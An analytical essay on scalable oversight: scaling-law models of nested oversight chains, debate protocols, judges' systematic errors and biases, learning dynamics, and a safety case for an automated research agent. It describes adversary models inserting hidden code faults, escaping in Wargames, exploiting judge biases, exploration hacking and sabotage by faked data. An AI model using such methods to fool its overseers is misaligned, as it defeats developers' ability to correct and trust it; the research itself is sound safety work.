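In the debate game, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are the adversaries. The main questions came from TruthfulQA, a set designed to catch models that repeat common human errors. Better judges were right more often, in line with earlier debate experiments. The debaters' ability made little difference, as Engels and colleagues expected, since a more persuasive debater faces a more persuasive opponent. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, but on a fourth, BoolQ, neither the judge's nor the debaters' ability made much difference.

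Mafia is a party game in which five villagers try to identify one secret enemy, the Mafia. The Mafia eliminates a player each night, and everyone discusses and votes on a suspect each day. Performance in both roles improved roughly linearly with ability, but detection improved faster than deception.

The code game started out in the overseers' favour. Even the strongest adversaries did not do significantly better than 50% against the weakest overseers. The adversaries' slope was steeper, so they would eventually overtake the overseers if both lines continued. However, stronger models won more often because more of their faults worked, not because the faults were harder to spot.

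In Wargames, each pair of models played 50 games, and a third model narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped. More capable overseers did better, but the adversary's capability made little difference to its results. Engels and colleagues warn against reading much into the high overall escape rate, because describing an escape in a story is very different from carrying one out.

The percentages in the last column are forecasts from the fitted curves, as Engels and colleagues did not run any chains. They assume that every model lies exactly on its line, ignore the plateaus, and use the number of steps that gives the best chance of success. According to their plain-language summary, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, success in these games falls to almost zero at a gap of around 1,000 points.

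The four percentages are also hard to compare. A debate has two sides, so a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, and 51.7% is barely better. A forecast near zero for debate would mean that the judge does far worse than chance. That seems unlikely when one of the two debaters is arguing for the right answer, so the debate line probably stops falling well before it gets near zero.

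### Multiplying the links

Suppose the first overseer and the final system are Δ points apart in general ability, and n steps divide this gap equally. At each step, a trusted overseer faces a system Δ/n points more able than itself. If the overseer wins, the system it faced becomes the next trusted overseer. The chain holds only if the overseers win all n games, so the model multiplies their chances:

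P(n) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The formula is simplest when both slopes are 1, so that a point of general ability is worth a point of skill in either role. Let a be the overseer's advantage, meaning how much higher the overseer's curve is than the adversary's at the same general ability. The adversary is then ahead by Δ/n − a points at every step, and

P(n) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Δ/n − a)/400))ⁿ.

For a total gap of 400 points, this gives:

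| Steps | Same curve: each step | Same curve: whole chain | Overseer's curve 400 higher: each step | Overseer's curve 400 higher: whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 9.1% | 9.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| **2** | 24.0% | 5.8% | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| **3** | 31.7% | 3.2% | 82.3% | 55.7% |
| **4** | 36.0% | 1.7% | 84.9% | 52.0% |

If both roles have the same curve, splitting the gap into more steps lowers the chance that every link holds. Smaller steps make each game easier for the overseer, but it is still slightly behind in every game, so its chance of winning each one is never more than half. The chance that the chain holds through each further step is therefore at most half the chance that it holds through the steps before, and the narrower gaps don't make up for this.

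If the overseer's curve is 400 points higher, a single step across the whole gap is an even match. With two steps, the overseer is 200 points ahead in each game and is more likely to win both than to win one even match. A third step improves the odds in each game again, but winning all three games is less likely than winning both games with two steps.

The steps can be unequal. If the overseer's curve is 400 points higher and the two steps cover 300 and 100 points, the chain holds with probability 54.3%, compared with 57.7% for two equal steps. Developers can only use the models they have, so real chains will usually be somewhat uneven.

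### When another step helps

When the overseer is so far ahead that each link rarely fails, replacing one step with two gives the chain twice as many chances to fail, but halving the gap Δ makes each failure 10^(Δ/800) times less likely. That factor is 3.2 for a gap of 400 points, so the second step helps, but only 1.8 for a gap of 200, so the second step makes the chain more likely to fail. The two effects cancel at a gap of about 241 points. Below that, one step is better than two no matter how large the overseer's advantage is.

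With smaller advantages, we can compare the formulas for one and two steps directly. Two steps are better when

10^(−a/400) < 1 − 2/10^(Δ/800).

This requires the overseer's curve to be at least 174 points higher at a gap of 400, but only 21 points higher at a gap of 1,000.

Engels and colleagues prove that one step is always best when the two curves are the same. They find numerically that one step is also best wherever the adversary has the advantage at equal ability. As the overseer's advantage grows, the best number of steps approaches Δ × ln(10)/400, or about one step for every 174 points of the gap in general ability. For a gap of 1,500 points this is 8.6, so nine steps are best.

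Nested oversight can then be much more likely to succeed than a single step. If the gap is 1,500 points and the overseer's curve is 1,000 points higher, a single step succeeds 5% of the time and a chain of nine steps succeeds 93% of the time. But even favourable games fall well short of the standard for nuclear reactors. To keep the chance of failure below one in 10,000 across a gap of only 400 points, the overseer's curve would have to be about 1,920 points higher, even with the best number of steps.

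For a given game, where the overseer's advantage at equal ability is fixed, a stronger final system is harder to oversee. In one of the paper's results, the difference in skill between the first overseer and the final system is fixed instead, and the chance of success rises as the gap in general ability grows. With no difference in skill, the best chance is 57.7% for a gap of 400 and 88.3% for a gap of 800. The chance rises because keeping the skill difference fixed as the gap grows means giving the overseer a larger advantage at equal ability.

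### Unequal slopes

If the overseer's curve is steeper than the adversary's, each newly trusted overseer is in a better position than the last. Suppose the curves start at the same height, with a slope of 1 for the overseer and 0.5 for the adversary. At a gap of 400, the chance of success is 24% with one step and 18% with two. At a gap of 1,200, it is 3.1% with one step, 7.5% with two, 9.1% with three and 8.9% with four. Larger gaps favor more steps, but the overall chance of success still falls as the gap grows.

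Engels and colleagues found this pattern in Mafia, debate and Wargames, where the best number of steps increased with the gap. The code game differed because its overseers start ahead but improve more slowly. Two steps were best over a middle range of gaps. Beyond that range, the adversaries had overtaken the overseers, and one step was best again.

For debate and Wargames, the recommended number of steps may depend on slopes in the adversary's fitted curve that are too small to measure reliably. If the curve were exactly flat, the system in the first step would be as skilled as the final system. The first game would then be as hard as overseeing the final system directly, and any further game could only lower the chain's chance of success, so one step would always be best. Longer chains can help only if the fitted curves rise a little, but the paper describes them as constant for debate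 and mostly constant for Wargames.

The lesson for protocol design depends less on exact values. Engels and colleagues recommend games that favour the overseer when both sides are equally able, and in which greater ability helps the overseer much more than the adversary.

### Links that depend on each other

Multiplying the links' chances of holding assumes that the links are independent, the same assumption made earlier for the critic and the human who reviewed a plan. Engels and colleagues measured only single games, so they could not estimate how one game's result affects the next. They acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors compound or shrink.

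Suppose two links each hold 76% of the time. Both hold about 58% of the time if they fail independently, 76% if a shared hidden weakness makes them always fail together, and 52% if they never fail together. Shared weaknesses therefore help a chain, which needs every link to hold, but they hurt layers of checks, such as the two critics reviewing one plan, where one good critic is enough. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines more generally whether alignment techniques fail independently or together.

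Dependence can also weaken the later links. An overseer that misses part of a problem may train its successor to miss it too. If the newly trusted system in this example is 100 points less skilled at oversight than its curve predicts, the two-step chain succeeds 48.6% of the time, compared with 50% for a single step.

### From winning a game to being trustworthy

The most doubtful assumption is that a system becomes trustworthy when its overseer wins. In the code game, the overseer wins by noticing a fault that the other model deliberately inserted. A developer would learn from this that the model had tried to sabotage the program, which does not justify making that model the next overseer. In debate, the overseer wins by judging a single question correctly, which is weak evidence that the debaters are safe.

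Something else has to convert a system that has been caught into one people can trust, perhaps by retraining it on what the overseer found. The product formula in effect gives this conversion a success rate of 100%. A chain of n games needs n − 1 conversions, since the final system doesn't oversee anything. If each conversion works 90% of the time and the overseer's curve is 400 points higher, two steps succeed with probability 51.9% and three with 45.1%. With the same curve, one step is best if conversions work less than 87% of the time.

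*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* describes a form of bootstrapping in which a stronger AI learns from people whom weaker AIs have made more competent. The argument for trusting this method is that everything the stronger AI can do comes from human supervision. That argument is much less convincing for a system that gets most of its abilities from pretraining, before anyone supervises its behaviour.

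Engels and colleagues suggest testing the conversion directly by training a series of models, each on the beliefs or behaviour of a weaker one, and measuring what happens along the chain. They also hope that more realistic games will eventually let researchers estimate the probability that a powerful AI escapes human control.

### Is one number per role enough?

The Elo formula predicts the result of every pairing from the difference between two ratings. This fails if styles of play matter. Suppose model A reliably beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. All three get the same rating, so the formula gives each a 50% chance in every game, even though one side reliably wins. This is especially a problem for a chain because each overseer faces one particular successor, and a rating averaged over many opponents may predict that result poorly.

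A rating can also combine skills that grow in different ways. To win the code game, an adversary has to write a fault that works and keep the overseer from noticing it. Only the first skill improved with general ability. Once nearly all of a model's faults work, getting better at writing them helps little, so the adversary's curve should level off unless models also get better at hiding faults. If the curve does level off, the straight-line forecast is too pessimistic for this game.

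Separate ratings for each role are at least better than a single rating for the whole game. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* gives seven models separate ratings as wolves and as villagers in Werewolf, a game much like Mafia. Each pair played only ten matches, so a model with an even chance of winning each match would often win as few as three or as many as seven. Ten matches per pair are enough to rank the models roughly, but too few to estimate a slope precisely.

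### Measuring ability and extending the lines

Chatbot Arena is a convenient measure of general ability because it covers models from many companies. But it records which answers people prefer, and people can prefer an answer for its tone or layout. It is also likely to fail when people can no longer tell which of two answers is better, which is the situation nested oversight is meant for. Their votes would then no longer separate a strong system from a much stronger one, so a gap of 400 points would no longer reliably measure a difference in ability.

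Even the headline figures are extrapolations. The listed models span 274 Arena points, so no overseer in the experiments faced an adversary 400 points stronger. An error of 0.25 in one slope shifts the predicted skill by 100 points over a 400-point gap, which changes the odds of a single step by a factor of 1.8. Over a 1,000-point gap, the factor is 4.2. Most of the models date from 2024 and early 2025. Current systems are far more capable, so many of the relevant overseers and adversaries now lie outside the range that Engels and colleagues measured.

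Their adversaries were also ordinary models instructed to deceive. Many are proprietary models that outsiders cannot fine-tune, so the researchers could not train the whole range to be deceptive. They note that prompting may understate what a truly adversarial system could do. If so, the adversaries' curves should be higher, and perhaps steeper, than the fitted ones.

No independent replication of the four curves seems to have appeared by late 2026. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites the model as a study of how oversight scales and calls its own work complementary. It seeks a numerical guarantee differently, by combining methods that make an AI agent act cautiously with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past cases to set limits on future errors.

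## What happens when the judge is wrong

A chain of overseers usually starts with a person, and every debate protocol described so far relies on human judgement. Most of the theorems either define the human's answer as correct or let it vary at random. Real judges also make systematic mistakes, which do much more damage than random ones.

Random mistakes, or noise, are the easiest to deal with, since a majority vote over repeated answers removes most of them. A vote doesn't help with consistent errors, where nearly everyone gets a certain question wrong. With a bias, the debaters can help cause the error. For example, a judge might decide correctly after hearing a plain argument but wrongly after hearing a cleverly presented one.

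### Steering towards a mistake

Suppose Alice defends a true claim with an argument of 100 steps. Bob picks one step, and a human judge checks only that step. The judge would wrongly reject one of the 100. If Bob picks at random, Alice loses 1% of the time, but if he knows which step the judge gets wrong, she always loses. Alice can also exploit the judge's errors to defend a false claim, if she can make it depend on a single false step that the judge wrongly accepts. Bob then loses even if he picks that step.

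The alternative is to have people check every step. If they err with probability e and all N answers have to be right, a true claim survives with probability (1 − e)^N. For e = 1% and N = 100, this is 37%. Now suppose the errors are fixed, and each step has a 1% chance of being one that people get wrong. The chance that the true claim wins is:

| | Judge checks one step | Judge checks all 100 |
|---|---|---|
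| **Noise** | 99% | 37% |
| **Fixed errors, Bob picks at random** | 99% | 37% |
| **Fixed errors, Bob knows where they are** | 37% | 37% |

If Bob knows the judge's weak spots, the debate saves 99% of the human labour but is exposed to just as many human errors. With 1,000 steps, Bob almost always wins.

Zhang and colleagues note the same trade-off for reviews in which one failed check rejects the claim. More checks make it harder for a false claim to pass, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail and leave the reviewer less effort for each check. Noise is therefore a serious problem for protocols that require a perfect record. In the earlier example of Li and colleagues' protocol, the developer accepted a claim only if Alice won all 293 runs. If the human errs 1% of the time, an honest Alice wins all 293 only about 5% of the time. The developer could allow a few losses, but a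 liar whom Bob catches as rarely as the theorem permits loses only about 2.5% of runs, compared with 1% for an honest Alice. The developer would need roughly 1,600 runs to tell them apart with 99% confidence.

Training can exploit the judge's weak spots even if nobody deliberately looks for them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that optimisation concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a system makes two sorts of mistake equally often, and reviewers catch 99% of one sort and 20% of the other. About 99% of the mistakes they miss are then of the second sort, and training rewards the work that contains those mistakes.

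### Errors in unknown places

Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open in 2023 whether debate can work when the oracle answers some questions incorrectly. They suggested studying errors on an arbitrary set of limited size, or on a randomly chosen set. The 37% in the table comes from a randomly chosen set, so even random errors are hard to handle if Bob knows where they are and the argument needs every step.

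Geoffrey Irving proposed a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), written for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The remedy assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob therefore gets the extra power to choose a set of at most a fraction ε of the questions and write the answer himself whenever the debate would consult a person about one of them.

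If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives the worst set of mistakes Bob could choose. Such an argument also survives people's real mistakes, since Bob could have chosen those. In the literature review, a majority of the 99 papers has to support the assumption, and ε = 5% lets Bob overturn four answers. Alice's argument survives if at least 54 papers support the assumption, but fails if only 52 do. This condition is close to the robustness that Chen and colleagues required for protocols with one prover, and it excludes the same delicate arguments.

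It is hard to decide which questions the 5% refers to. People may be right about 99% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could lead them to very unusual ones. If people are wrong about 10,000 out of a million ordinary questions, a debate that consults them 100 times could take every question from those 10,000. Developers can watch trained debaters to see which questions debates reach, but they would then have to assume that people are mostly right about those questions. That is less safe than assuming they are mostly right about ordinary questions.

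A commenter illustrated the problem by replacing the human with an oracle that can tell whether a computer program ever stops. Suppose the debate is about one program, and Bob can change the oracle's answers for a fraction ε of all programs. Every question relevant to that program may fall within this limit, so Bob can change all the relevant answers and Alice has almost no chance. This assumes that Bob chooses which answers to change after he hears the question.

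Bob's set is also far too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. The judge can ask Cliff whether he would reject a given question, rewinding him after each answer as in Guan and colleagues' protocol. She also tests him on random questions to check that he doesn't reject more than he is allowed. But Cliff has to work out a great deal in advance. Irving considers building him up gradually during the debate, but does not know how to do this when questions in different branches overlap.

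Choosing ε is difficult too, because many of the questions have no answer key. One suggestion in the discussion was to compare ordinary answers with those of larger, more expert teams that have more time. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it a little. This second method would set ε by how much caution still allows useful progress, which may have little to do with how often people are wrong.

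### A judge who runs out of time

A judge can also reach the wrong conclusion without getting a single fact wrong. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, describe the world as a long list of features, each a number from 0 to 1. The question asks for a quantity that depends on some of these features, such as the probability that a bridge is safe. Both debaters know the whole list, and the game goes as follows:

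1. Each debater gives an answer between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's.
2. They take turns revealing one feature at a time, for N rounds. A random draw decides who starts. They don't lie about features, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it.
3. The judge updates her beliefs by the rules of probability and arrives at an estimate.
4. Each debater's payoff is the opponent's distance from the estimate minus their own.

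If the answers are 0.8 and 0.3 and the judge ends at 0.7, the first debater earns 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 and the other loses 0.3. The judge's one mistake is to treat the features as if the debaters had not selected them to suit their case.

Debate favours the truth in this game if the answer depends on at most N features, because an honest debater can then reveal all of them whatever the opponent does. If the answer depends on even one more feature, the judge can end up badly wrong. Suppose a bridge is safe exactly when all 11 of its cables are sound, and the debate lasts ten rounds, so N is 10. All the cables are sound. The honest debater shows the judge ten of them, while the opponent reveals only irrelevant details, such as the colour of the paint. If the judge thinks the last cable is as likely to be faulty as sound, she gives the bridge a 50% chance of being safe. If she thinks sound cables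 are extremely rare, she puts that chance near zero, which is almost the largest possible error.

Debates can also fail when each new fact reverses the judge's opinion. Suppose the question is whether the number of sound cables is odd, and the judge confidently expects every unseen cable to be faulty. Each sound cable a debater reveals then changes her answer, so whoever speaks last has a large advantage. A dishonest debater can also stall by raising plausible problems that each take the honest debater several turns to explain away.

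Independent pieces of evidence cause less trouble. Suppose 20 studies each double the odds that a drug works, and three studies each divide the odds by eight. If the odds start even, all 23 studies together bring them to 2,048 to 1 in favour. After three rounds, though, the judge has heard the three strongest studies on each side, and the odds are 64 to 1 against. They are even after nine rounds and reach 2,048 to 1 in favour after 20.

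Kovařík and Carey suggest modelling a biased judge as one who starts with the wrong beliefs, and they warn that failures otherwise confined to unlucky cases might become normal with such a judge. In the drug example, a judge who starts at 64 to 1 against needs 15 rounds instead of nine to reach even odds. A longer debate can correct this bias because she still weighs each study properly, but it would not correct a judge who consistently misreads the studies.

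They also propose reversing the speaking order as a test, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. If the judge ends at 0.3 in one order and 0.7 in the other, any answer between these is optimal for the debaters, and at least one of the judge's two final answers is 0.2 or more from the truth. A large difference is therefore a bad sign, but a small one proves little, because the debate in the bridge example fails even though the order makes no difference.

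### Biases that debaters can use

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested 369 people as judges of AI debates about detective stories. Each person read one debate and decided which of two suspects was guilty. In most of the debates, either the truthful side or its opponent presented its case in a way designed to exploit a known bias. On average, these presentations shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

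A shift of 8.6 percentage points in judges' accuracy can decide a close question. If each judge has a 55% chance of siding with the truth, a majority of 231 independent judges is right about 94% of the time. If the liar alone exploits the judges' bias and lowers that chance to 46.4%, the majority is right about 14% of the time.

The experiment may overstate the effect in a real debate. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, and they left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never replied to the manipulation. A reply might help, since people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. On the other hand, the researchers only instructed the models to argue this way, and training might produce more effective methods.

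Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This apparent failure of Kovařík and Carey's test is inconclusive because the experiment used only four stories and never reversed the order within a story. The two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may just have been easier.

Debate can still help human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that people corrected their judgements in debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries.

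### Confirmation bias in overseers

A judge who expects the AI system to be right may defer to it even without clever rhetoric. Recchia and colleagues studied this with 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first estimated the probability of each answer. They then read an answer by GPT-4, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and revised their estimates. After about 20 minutes of researching the question online, they gave a final estimate. Half of them also received a checklist that GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer.

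The lists didn't improve accuracy. Participants who received them were right 73% of the time and those who didn't were right 74% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone was right on 75% of the questions. Another ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73%, and two of them did better than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment.

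Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases. Their written explanations suggest this happened because many took a failure to find anything that contradicted the answer as evidence for it. The lists of suggested points were also weak, with experts judging that only 39% of the points on the wrongly answered questions would lead a non-expert towards the truth. Participants who were paid an extra $15 for each correct answer also became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers.

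Comparing an overseer's accuracy with the model's can be misleading. Suppose a person knows the answer to 20% of the questions, and the model is right on 75% of the others. If she answers what she knows and defers to the model on the rest, she gets 80% right without detecting any of its mistakes. Recchia and colleagues found signs of this strategy when they reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. This strategy helps less as models learn what their overseers know.

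An earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues gives some support to the idea behind debate. Each of its 192 participants discussed four questions with a weaker model, and half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. Reading the arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but the participants who read them did better on questions where the model's own answer was wrong. That comparison was exploratory, and neither experiment included a debate with several rounds, so the experiments are better evidence of the bias than of how well debate would counter it.

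Designers may be able to correct for an evaluator's bias if they can predict it. In an early robotics experiment, evaluators watching a video approved of a simulated hand that seemed to be grasping a ball but was only in front of it. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose treating such feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator believed she saw. Her approval then teaches the system to grasp the ball rather than to appear to grasp it. They prove that this can recover what she values if her beliefs across all the observations vary enough to separate the features she cares about. The designers also need a suitable model of those beliefs, though it doesn't have to match them exactly. The method can't correct errors that the designers share with the evaluator, because they would build the same errors into their model of her.

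## Whether training finds the winning strategies, and what follows for deployment

Even if the judge never errs, a theorem about best play shows only that certain strategies exist, and training may not find them. A language model starts with poor strategies and adjusts them slightly after each batch of debates. Whether it gets near an equilibrium depends on how it learns and what it knows about the judge.

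### Learning with little regret

Game theorists often measure learning in repeated games by regret. A player's external regret is the payoff the best single strategy in hindsight would have earned, minus the payoff the player got. Suppose Alice won 60 of 100 debates, and the best fixed way of arguing would have won 70 against the same moves by Bob. Her regret is 10, or 0.1 per debate. In a zero-sum game, if both players' regret per round falls to zero, their average play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

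Some learning methods guarantee this whatever the opponent does. Their total regret over T debates grows like √(T ln N), where N is the number of strategies. The logarithm matters a great deal when strategies are text. If a strategy is a 200-word message from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, N is 50,000²⁰⁰, but ln N is only about 2,164. Ignoring constant factors, regret per debate then falls to 0.1 after about 216,000 debates.

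The standard methods are hard to compute because they keep a separate score for every strategy. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced the scores with a procedure that finds the best reply to the opponent's moves so far, much as a capable model might. They also call this procedure an oracle, but it doesn't involve human judgement. An efficient method that relies on exact best replies can have regret that grows like √N. In matching pennies, for example, a player who always makes the best reply to the opponent's past moves is predictable, so the opponent can win every round. The method works if the procedure adds random noise to the strategies' scores before choosing the highest.

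Chen and colleagues also ran 100 debates per setting with GPT-3.5, adding noise to the debaters' choice of words and to the judge's scores that the debaters saw. The judge chose the right answer more often with both kinds of noise than with neither, but the result was barely significant (p = 0.045 in a one-sided test). The models did not learn from one debate to the next, so the experiment is weak evidence about training.

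Most of the possible messages are gibberish, and a learner should be able to ignore them. *The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) assumes that r of the N strategies always beat all the others, but that the player doesn't know which. Its method starts a list with one strategy and repeatedly adds best replies. A best reply is always one of the r good strategies, so the list stays short. The paper bounds swap regret, a stricter measure, which is how much a player would have gained by replacing every use of one strategy with another. Over T rounds, the bound grows like √(T r³ ln r), and the computing time per round doesn't depend on N. Ignoring constants, bringing swap regret down to 0.1 per round takes about 230,000 rounds for 10 good strategies and 460 million for 100.

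Buzaglo and colleagues' assumption fits the task of telling grammatical sentences from gibberish, but not that of telling honest arguments from dishonest ones, since an argument that works against one opponent may fail against another. They acknowledge that it may be too restrictive in other settings, and they have not yet tried the method on language models.

Both papers count finding the best reply as a single step, although finding the best argument is most of what a debater has to learn. The convergence result also applies to play averaged over all of training, whereas developers normally deploy the final model. The required precision can also be very high. In the earlier example of prover-estimator debate, Alice's payoff had to be within 1/25,600 of its equilibrium value. At the rate above, reaching regret that small would take about 1.4 trillion debates, and a strategy for several rounds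 involves far more choices than one message.

### Learning what convinces the judge

In a best-reply procedure, the debaters can also see which arguments the judge accepts, whereas in practice they would have to discover this. Lechner and colleagues study debaters who know only that the judge belongs to a set of possible judges. In each round, a question arrives, Alice proposes yes or no, she and Bob debate, and the judge gives a verdict. Nobody tells the debaters the right answer. The measure of success is the number of mistakes, meaning rounds in which Alice proposes the wrong answer.

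Winning as often as possible is a poor goal for Bob. In the worst case, Alice is always right and has arguments he cannot refute, so he loses every round whatever he does. Every strategy, including giving in, is then equally good if he cares only about this worst case.

Suppose the same question comes up 1,000 times and Alice has two possible arguments. One is conclusive, so the judge gives the right answer whatever Bob replies. The other is inconclusive, so the verdict depends on Bob's reply. Alice knows neither the right answer nor which argument is conclusive. She picks one of the four combinations of answer and argument at random and changes it only when she loses. With probability 1/4, she starts with the wrong answer and the inconclusive argument. If Bob gives in, she keeps winning and never finds out that she is wrong. The expected number of mistakes over the 1,000 rounds is then at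 least 250, although the expected number of debates Alice loses is at most 1.5.

Regret is a better goal because it doesn't count losses that Bob could not have avoided. To keep his regret low, he has to refute every claim he can. Alice then keeps losing until she finds the right answer and the conclusive argument, so she makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

Lechner and colleagues prove that the number of mistakes is at most Alice's regret plus Bob's. A round is irrefutable if Alice gives the right answer with arguments that no reply could defeat, so she makes no mistake in those rounds. In every other round, one debater loses, and the loss counts toward that debater's regret. If Alice loses 10 of 100 rounds and Bob loses the other 90, of which 85 were irrefutable, their regrets are 10 and 5, so Alice made at most 15 mistakes.

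### When cooperation learns faster

The bound is useful only if both regrets can be small. Another of the paper's examples has one easy question, which the judge gets right whatever anyone says, and infinitely many hard questions, whose answer is always no. For each hard question, Alice has to guess which of two arguments will convince the judge, and Bob can refute the other. If every round brings a new hard question, no strategy can keep Alice's expected regret over T rounds below T/2.

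Suppose Alice guesses at random on the easy question and never learns from the verdicts. Her expected regret is also at most T/2, so she is optimal by the worst-case standard. But if the easy question comes up every round, she is wrong half the time. Debaters who cooperate to get the answers right make at most one mistake, because they learn the answer from the first verdict on the easy question.

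The example shows that minimising worst-case regret doesn't guarantee learning, but not that opposition prevents it, since an opposed Alice who remembered the first verdict would do just as well. Cooperation is also hard to arrange with untrusted models. The theory assumes that both debaters want to be right, but a developer who sees only verdicts cannot directly reward them for being right.

Lechner and colleagues work out the lowest limit on mistakes that cooperating debaters can guarantee without randomising. They represent the possible interactions as a tree. At each step, the debaters choose an answer and a transcript, and the environment chooses the verdict and the next question. Every path must be consistent with at least one possible judge. A path's score is the largest number of mistakes the debaters could have made on it, consistent with the verdicts so far. The debaters try to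 minimise this score and the environment tries to maximise it. The value of this game, called the debate learning dimension, equals the best possible guarantee, so learning with a limited number of mistakes is possible exactly when the dimension is finite.

### How misjudged debates multiply

Here d is this dimension, not the depth of the argument as in earlier sections. In debate, if the judge gives the wrong verdict in up to k rounds, these errors can force the learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answer after each guess, k wrong labels add roughly k mistakes.

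The proof uses a single question and 4d possible arguments. Either the answer is no and the judge rejects every argument, or the answer is yes and exactly one argument convinces her. The debaters can test two arguments per debate, so they need 2d debates to test them all. If Alice alternates between yes and no in the meantime, she makes d mistakes. If the judge wrongly rejects the convincing argument the first k times she hears it, the debaters have to test every argument k + 1 times. With d = 10 and k = 5, this takes 120 debates and 60 mistakes, compared with 20 debates and 10 mistakes when k = 0. No other way of testing the arguments can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

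A judge who is nearly always right can therefore still teach very little. In the same construction with d = 100, misjudging one debate in 200 can leave about a quarter of Alice's answers wrong.

For k ≥ 1, Lechner and colleagues also give a method that makes at most 16dk mistakes on average. It runs 4k copies of the best learner, proposes the answer most of them give, and lets one random copy conduct the debate and learn from the verdict. At most k copies receive a wrong verdict. When the majority is wrong, at least 2k copies are wrong, and at least k of these have received only correct verdicts. The method picks one of those k with probability at least 1/4, and each can make only d mistakes before it has learned.

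These are worst cases with carefully placed errors, but in another example the misjudged rounds are random. Three of the four possible exchanges on each question lead to the right verdict. Without the misjudged rounds, cooperating debaters who randomise make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they play. If the judge also gives the wrong verdict in a random third of rounds, the chance of a right verdict is 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. The verdicts then contain no information, and half the answers are wrong however long training lasts.

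### Prover-estimator debate under reinforcement learning

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models on prover-estimator debate, which, according to its theorem, gives mostly correct answers near an equilibrium. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Alice and Bob both started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. Each debate was about the claim that a certain answer was correct. Stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged the final sub-claims by majority vote in place of the human.

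Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per question. Bob learned after every iteration from his Brier score, the squared difference between his probability and the truth. Lower scores are better, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. Alice learned after every fifth iteration, through reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed at around 0.6, and his Brier score fluctuated without steadily improving. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and a measure of how far she had moved from the original model barely changed. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did little better, though the larger one took four days to train for 120 iterations.

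Guan and Hou compare the results with what the theory assumes:

| What the theory assumes | What happened |
|---|---|
| **Bob's probabilities are well calibrated** | They didn't improve consistently. In a sample transcript they were all near 0.5, although Bob had the passage |
| **Small errors in sub-claims have limited effects** | Sub-claims drifted away from the claim they were meant to support |
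| **Each debater plays close to a best response** | Alice barely changed, and her reward stayed near or below zero |
| **The final check is reliable** | The rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale, but their experiment is too small to support that. Alice learned only after every fifth iteration, so the smallest model had at most 20 updates, and the flat measure of change suggests that she never began to learn, rather than that she learned a bad strategy. The debates were also shallow and included no deliberately obfuscated arguments, so the experiment didn't test the problem the protocol was designed for. It does show that a correct reward rule is not enough when the models cannot yet write sensible sub-claims. Guan and Hou propose making the final checks reliable first, then training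 Bob alone, and then training the two together.

### Four claims between the game and safe use

Suppose training does work. A developer still needs an argument that the resulting system is safe to use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research for an AI company inside an offline data centre. Developers send it a question, it works for perhaps 12 hours, and it returns something like a research paper. They then reset the data centre. The main danger they analyse is sabotage, such as faked experimental data. The argument needs all four of the claims listed in the first section:

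| Claim | Evidence the developer would offer | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| **Training came close to an equilibrium** | A proof that suitable debaters exist, diminishing returns from training, and tests for unexplored strategies | Nobody has a reliable test for unexplored strategies |
| **A system near an equilibrium makes few mistakes** | A theorem about the protocol and trials of human judgement | Unstable arguments and systematic human error |
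| **The error rate stays low during use** | Continued training on debates about the system's work | A correction comes after the damage |
| **The setting can tolerate the remaining errors** | An analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take | Errors may come together |

Diminishing returns are weak support for the first claim. The reward curves in Guan and Hou's experiment were also flat, because the models had learned so little. Exploration hacking could also cause flat rewards. If a model that knows a winning objection raises it in only one debate in a million, the chance that it appears in 10,000 training debates is only 1%. One proposed test is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that neither was holding back, but if Bob avoids an objection in ordinary training, he may avoid it in the test too.

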